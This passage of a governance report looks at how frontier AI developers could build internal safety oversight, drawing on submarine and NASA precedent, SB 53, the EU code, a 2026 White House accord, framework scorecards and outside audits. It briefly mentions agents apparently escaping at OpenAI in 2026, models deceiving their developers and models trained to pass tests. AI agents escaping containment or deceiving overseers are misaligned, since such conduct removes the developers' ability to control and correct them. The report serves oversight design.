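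The evidence on incentives also conflicts. Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review, but diversity evaluations helped one group of employees slightly and were associated with losses for another. A company that copies Microsoft should probably also appoint someone to follow up on the results, since evaluations worked better for white women where someone had that job.

### What transfers to an AI developer

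SUBSAFE works partly because its requirements are clear and achievable. AI developers have few requirements like that. Anthropic could not tell from its own tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and even an independent authority can't enforce a threshold when nobody can tell whether it has been crossed. But SUBSAFE covers flooding and leaves much else about a submarine to others. Its closest equivalent at an AI developer would cover containment, where the requirements are easier to state. Someone can check whether a training run had internet access, whether monitoring was on and who could copy the weights. An independent authority could be responsible for those rules now and take on tests of dangerous abilities as the methods improve.

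The speed of AI development causes a different problem. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises a June 2024 workshop where speakers disagreed less than one might expect about borrowing from older industries. Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation with long experience of nuclear safety, suggested adapting nuclear frameworks to AI. Missy Cummings of George Mason University warned that AI needs constant updating and that a system built for one setting may fail in another. She cited the self-driving car company Cruise, which expanded in San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses.

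At one major model every 110 days, a director with the Navy's eight-year minimum term would see about 26 models. A long term still makes sense because it protects the director, and that protection does not depend on the technology. Long-lived exceptions make much less sense, since NASA's waivers outlasted the reasoning behind them and an AI developer's could do so within a year. The simplest remedy is for every exception to expire with the model it was granted for, so the next team has to ask again. The company should also report the number and age of open exceptions to the board each quarter.

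Oversight structures also decay faster at AI developers. Seventeen years passed between the two shuttle disasters, while OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted less than a year and a half. An annual review of the safety function's budget and rank would have been frequent enough for NASA, but not for OpenAI. Directors could check the six points of the bank index each quarter in a few minutes. These include whether the safety officer is still an executive, how that officer's pay compares with the head of research's, and how often the board's safety committee has met. There is no evidence that a particular score is enough, but directors should ask questions if the score falls.

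Measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli had a share price for every bank on every trading day, and Kalev and colleagues had 16,265 yearly records. Severe AI accidents are rare, and each company has only a few models. Suppose that oversight halves the chance of a severe accident from 2% to 1% per model. After ten models, or about three years, a company with the oversight would have a 90% chance of having had no severe accident, and a company without it would have an 82% chance. Even after 100 models, which would take 30 years at the present pace, the chances would be 37% and 13%. A chief executive would therefore be wrong to cite three years without a severe accident as proof that the safety team is unnecessary, and a safety officer would be wrong to take credit for them.

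Overseers therefore have to count smaller things, such as missed alerts, skipped reviews and models that did something nobody had authorised. Incentives can easily distort these counts. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any. At an AI developer, a bonus for a quarter without incidents would distort the counts, and so would a safety budget that shrinks when the counts fall.

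Oversight also depends on who decides what counts as a safety incident. Shuttle managers classed foam strikes as a maintenance issue, NASA at first left Starliner off its list of mishaps, and in July 2026 OpenAI's leaders treated a sign that agents were escaping as an outage to repair. In each case, the people who chose the label also had a schedule or a reputation to protect. The Columbia investigators proposed that an independent authority decide what is an anomaly. An AI company could do this without a settled science of AI risk by giving its safety officer the final say on how staff classify incidents.

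## Using outside obligations and outside checks

A chief executive who gives the safety officer the final say on classifying incidents can withdraw that authority the next day. Withdrawing it is harder when somebody outside the company expects the officer's work. Since January 2026, for example, California has required the largest AI developers to send its emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A company that closed the team assessing those risks would still owe the state its next summary, and the state could fine it if that summary were false. This gives company lawyers, who might otherwise want reviewers to write less down, a reason to defend the team.

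But the law usually requires a document, which a company can produce without its reviewers. It could dismiss them and have two lawyers write the summary from old test results. This would be means-ends decoupling again, this time to satisfy a regulator.

An overseer can use the law to protect internal safety oversight by writing the oversight function into a document that the law enforces. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish their reasons for any material change within 30 days. If a developer's framework says that a board committee appoints the safety officer and sets the officer's computing allowance, managers cannot legally cut the allowance unless the developer changes the framework and publicly explains why.

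Unfortunately, the same rule rewards vague promises. A company that promises to finish its tests ten working days before release risks a fine if it finishes them in eight, while a company that says it "may consider" further tests does not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents for their legal duties that are separate from their more ambitious policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, judged Anthropic's older policy more comprehensive than its compliance document. Vagueness has other causes too. xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework in August 2025, the month before SB 53 became law.

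The overseer should ask for a few precise promises that management can keep whatever the tests find, such as promises about who appoints the officer, who receives the findings and how many days a review gets. Test methods can stay flexible. Lawyers will accept a promise about who receives a report more readily than one about what it will conclude.

### What the law requires inside companies

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI.

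| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Governance | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance and internal use | Publish and follow a framework | Assign responsibility for risk at every level, with enough staff, money and computing power |
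| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle catastrophic risk; an anonymous channel inside large developers | No rules of its own | Protection under EU whistleblower law; the code also bars retaliation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

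SB 53's anonymous channel is the most useful of these to an overseer. The company must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and must pass concerns to its officers and directors every quarter. A reviewer whose manager ignores a warning therefore has a legal route to the board. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with a different job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

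The statute's definition of an incident is much narrower than an overseer's should be. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside it. A safety officer who adopted the legal definition to save effort might ignore the kind of event that led OpenAI to transform its controls in 2026.

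Fines under the state laws are also small. A $1 million fine is a fifth of the $5 million cost of delay in the earlier example, so a company that considered only money would skip the review and pay the fine. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Under the European rules, a company with $10 billion in revenue could face a $300 million fine, enough to change that decision.

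The EU code also comes closest to requiring an oversight function. It calls for signatories to say who on the board oversees systemic risk, which managers own it, who supports and monitors those managers, and who gives independent assurance that the arrangements work. This is the three lines model with board oversight added. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, as thezvi reported in *The Week in AI Governance*, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to find its own way to show compliance.

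States have begun to require outside checks as well. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported (MLex, 2026). In September California focused instead on the competence of auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In Congress, three proposals for a federal regulator of frontier AI (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act) were pending in early December 2026.

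### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review calls Musk's business xAI, while CNA calls it SpaceX, after his rocket company, which took over xAI earlier in the year.

The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of oversight. Internal controls should monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should make sure that these controls work and that any faults get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same things. An independent board committee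 should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company deals with the problems.

The term "internal team" could mean either an oversight function or an internal audit unit. A company might give that title to its existing safety staff, including people who designed the controls, so an overseer who gets to define the team should exclude those designers.

The accord creates no legal duty and no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment objects to the accord's central sentence, in which the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official writes that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise.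 By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The criticism is a little too harsh, since the accord also contains the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", but no agency is responsible for checking that they do.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* found little in the four commitments that frontier companies had not already promised. That is accurate for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both recently offered outside evaluators access like that of employees, but less so for Meta and Nvidia, whose published frameworks did not mention internal audit when Stelling and colleagues read them. *AISN #83* suggested that the firmest promise, that the companies "will meet regularly" to set safety standards, might matter most. Fear of antitrust law has discouraged such meetings, and customers had already sued several of the companies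 for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Company lawyers may stay cautious because a president's signature doesn't change antitrust law.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, could indirectly give the accord some force, because it acts against companies that deceive their customers. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over claims about an AI marketing service. A developer that told customers an independent auditor was checking its models, when none was, might face the same kind of charge. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and is a vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He has also warned against companies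 that use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, so he may be reluctant to impose new duties. A deception case would also punish only false statements, which a company can avoid by saying very little.

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates, as CNA reported.

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The internal team, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public timetable for its technical controls |
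| 31 January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls and, though the companies only "aim" for this, a compliance review by independent directors |

Three days later, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, so an auditor hired on 31 December would report in mid or late February at the earliest. A board committee that met by 31 January would therefore have only management's account and the new internal team's first impressions. The overseer should ask the committee to schedule its second meeting now, for March, and have the auditor attend.

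The accord sets no qualifications for auditors either. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring an accountancy firm that has never tested a model, and politics may push companies towards such firms. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to the work, because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. An "independent" board committee also has limited power when one person controls the company, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect directors.

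### How twelve published frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what companies had promised before the accord by scoring twelve developers' frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a decent one with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we may" scored lower than those worded as "we will". The criteria carried different weights within four areas, and each area counted equally towards the overall score. Anthropic's overall 34% is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance.

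That was the highest total. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The governance results are the most relevant to oversight functions.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | How the others did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic at 25%; nine at 10% or below |
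| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight at 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All twelve at 0% |

Even Microsoft's 50% was generous, since its framework said only that the company's general internal audit applied. A company that copied the best rival on every criterion would have scored 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem with governance is that companies haven't adopted known practices, because banks and airlines worked out long ago what a risk officer or audit unit should do. The same copying would have earned only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

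The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do. OpenAI scored zero for internal audit because its framework did not mention the subject, but the company may have had auditors anyway. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that should have contained them. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Google's framework hedged more, while a rival scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

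Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all changed or added to their frameworks since, so their scores are out of date. Google DeepMind, for example, scored 12% on governance when its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". If the six signatories of the accord write the four layers into their frameworks as promised, their governance scores should rise sharply in 2027. Readers will then need other evidence to tell whether anything changed inside the companies.

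### What an outside auditor has to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a serious outside check would involve. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organisation, including models it never releases, because a model can do harm before release and a badly run company can have a sound model.

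The paper names several kinds of evidence that auditors need. The second column below applies each kind to an oversight function.

| Evidence | What the auditor could settle with it |
|---|---|
| Model internals and training processes | Whether the model that passed the tests is the one in use, and whether its training taught it to pass them |
| Records of how the company allocates computing power | Whether safety staff got their allowance, and whether any large run escaped review |
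| Governance records | Who approved each step, on what date, and whether objections reached them |
| Staff interviews | Whether the records match what people actually did |

Computing records deserve more attention than they usually get. An auditor who had them could have quickly determined whether OpenAI's Superalignment team received the computing power it was promised. Interviews are the easiest evidence for a company to compromise, because it can choose who speaks or send a manager to listen.

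Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels so that readers know how much an audit proves. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires auditors to see more private information and examine more of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So no auditor hired under the White House deadline will be able to rule out that the company misled them, and an honest report would say so on its first page.

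Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits can decay into a "checkbox exercise". They recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, disclose their financial ties, and wait before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each finding should state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold, since a new model or changed safeguard can make a report misleading within days. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

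Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The access they ask for isn't unusual, though, because companies already show secrets under strict terms to financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers hired to test their defences.

An overseer can put much of this into the contract that a signatory must negotiate in December. The board committee should choose the auditor and receive the full report, because otherwise the managers under review would do both. The contract should set a finishing date, allow private interviews, and let the auditor add tests. It should also let the auditor publish a summary in which the company may correct factual errors but which it may not rewrite. No framework in SaferAI's study promised this. Management will probably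 resist publication most. If it refuses, the committee can at least insist that the company publish the auditor's name, the assurance level and the dates of the work.

### A checklist for judging an oversight function

A director, auditor or job applicant can learn a great deal from five questions, provided that they compare each document with what people did.

| Question | Document to ask for | How to check it | Bad sign |
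|---|---|---|---|
| Has the function ever refused anything? | Two or three years of decisions, with refusals and conditions | Find the launches that moved or never happened | No refusals, or nobody can name who refused |
| Do teams carry out its recommendations? | A list with an owner and a date for each | Pick five that the list marks as done and ask an engineer to show the change | The same item returns every quarter |
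| Do reviews finish before launch? | Review dates beside release dates | Compare them with records of which models ran, and for whom | Reviews that end on launch day, or models with no approval |
| Does it keep its budget? | Approved staff, money and computing power beside the actual figures | Look at the computing logs | Cuts in the middle of the year |
| Can its staff reach the board? | Minutes of committee meetings held without managers | Ask a junior reviewer how to contact a director, and when anyone last did | The reviewer doesn't know |

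Refusals are the hardest of these to interpret. Suppose that one model in ten deserves a refusal and the function carries out 13 full reviews a year. A competent reviewer would have about a 25% chance of refusing nothing in the first year, but less than a 2% chance over three years. One year without refusals is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but three should worry a director. Many refusals don't prove that the reviews are good either, because teams may be submitting unfinished work. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a refusal on record, but a director would still want to know whether the safety staff or the chief executive made the decision.

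The third question is the best one for someone with only an hour. Managers can write a recommendation so that it is easy to complete, but the dates on server records are hard to dispute. People outside the company can do a rougher version of this check by comparing release dates with the dates on published safety reports, and by reading successive versions of the framework for places where "will" has become "may".

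Overseers should answer the five questions themselves every quarter and send all the answers, including unfavorable ones, to the board committee. If they wait for an auditor to discover late reviews, they will find it harder to argue that they need more staff.
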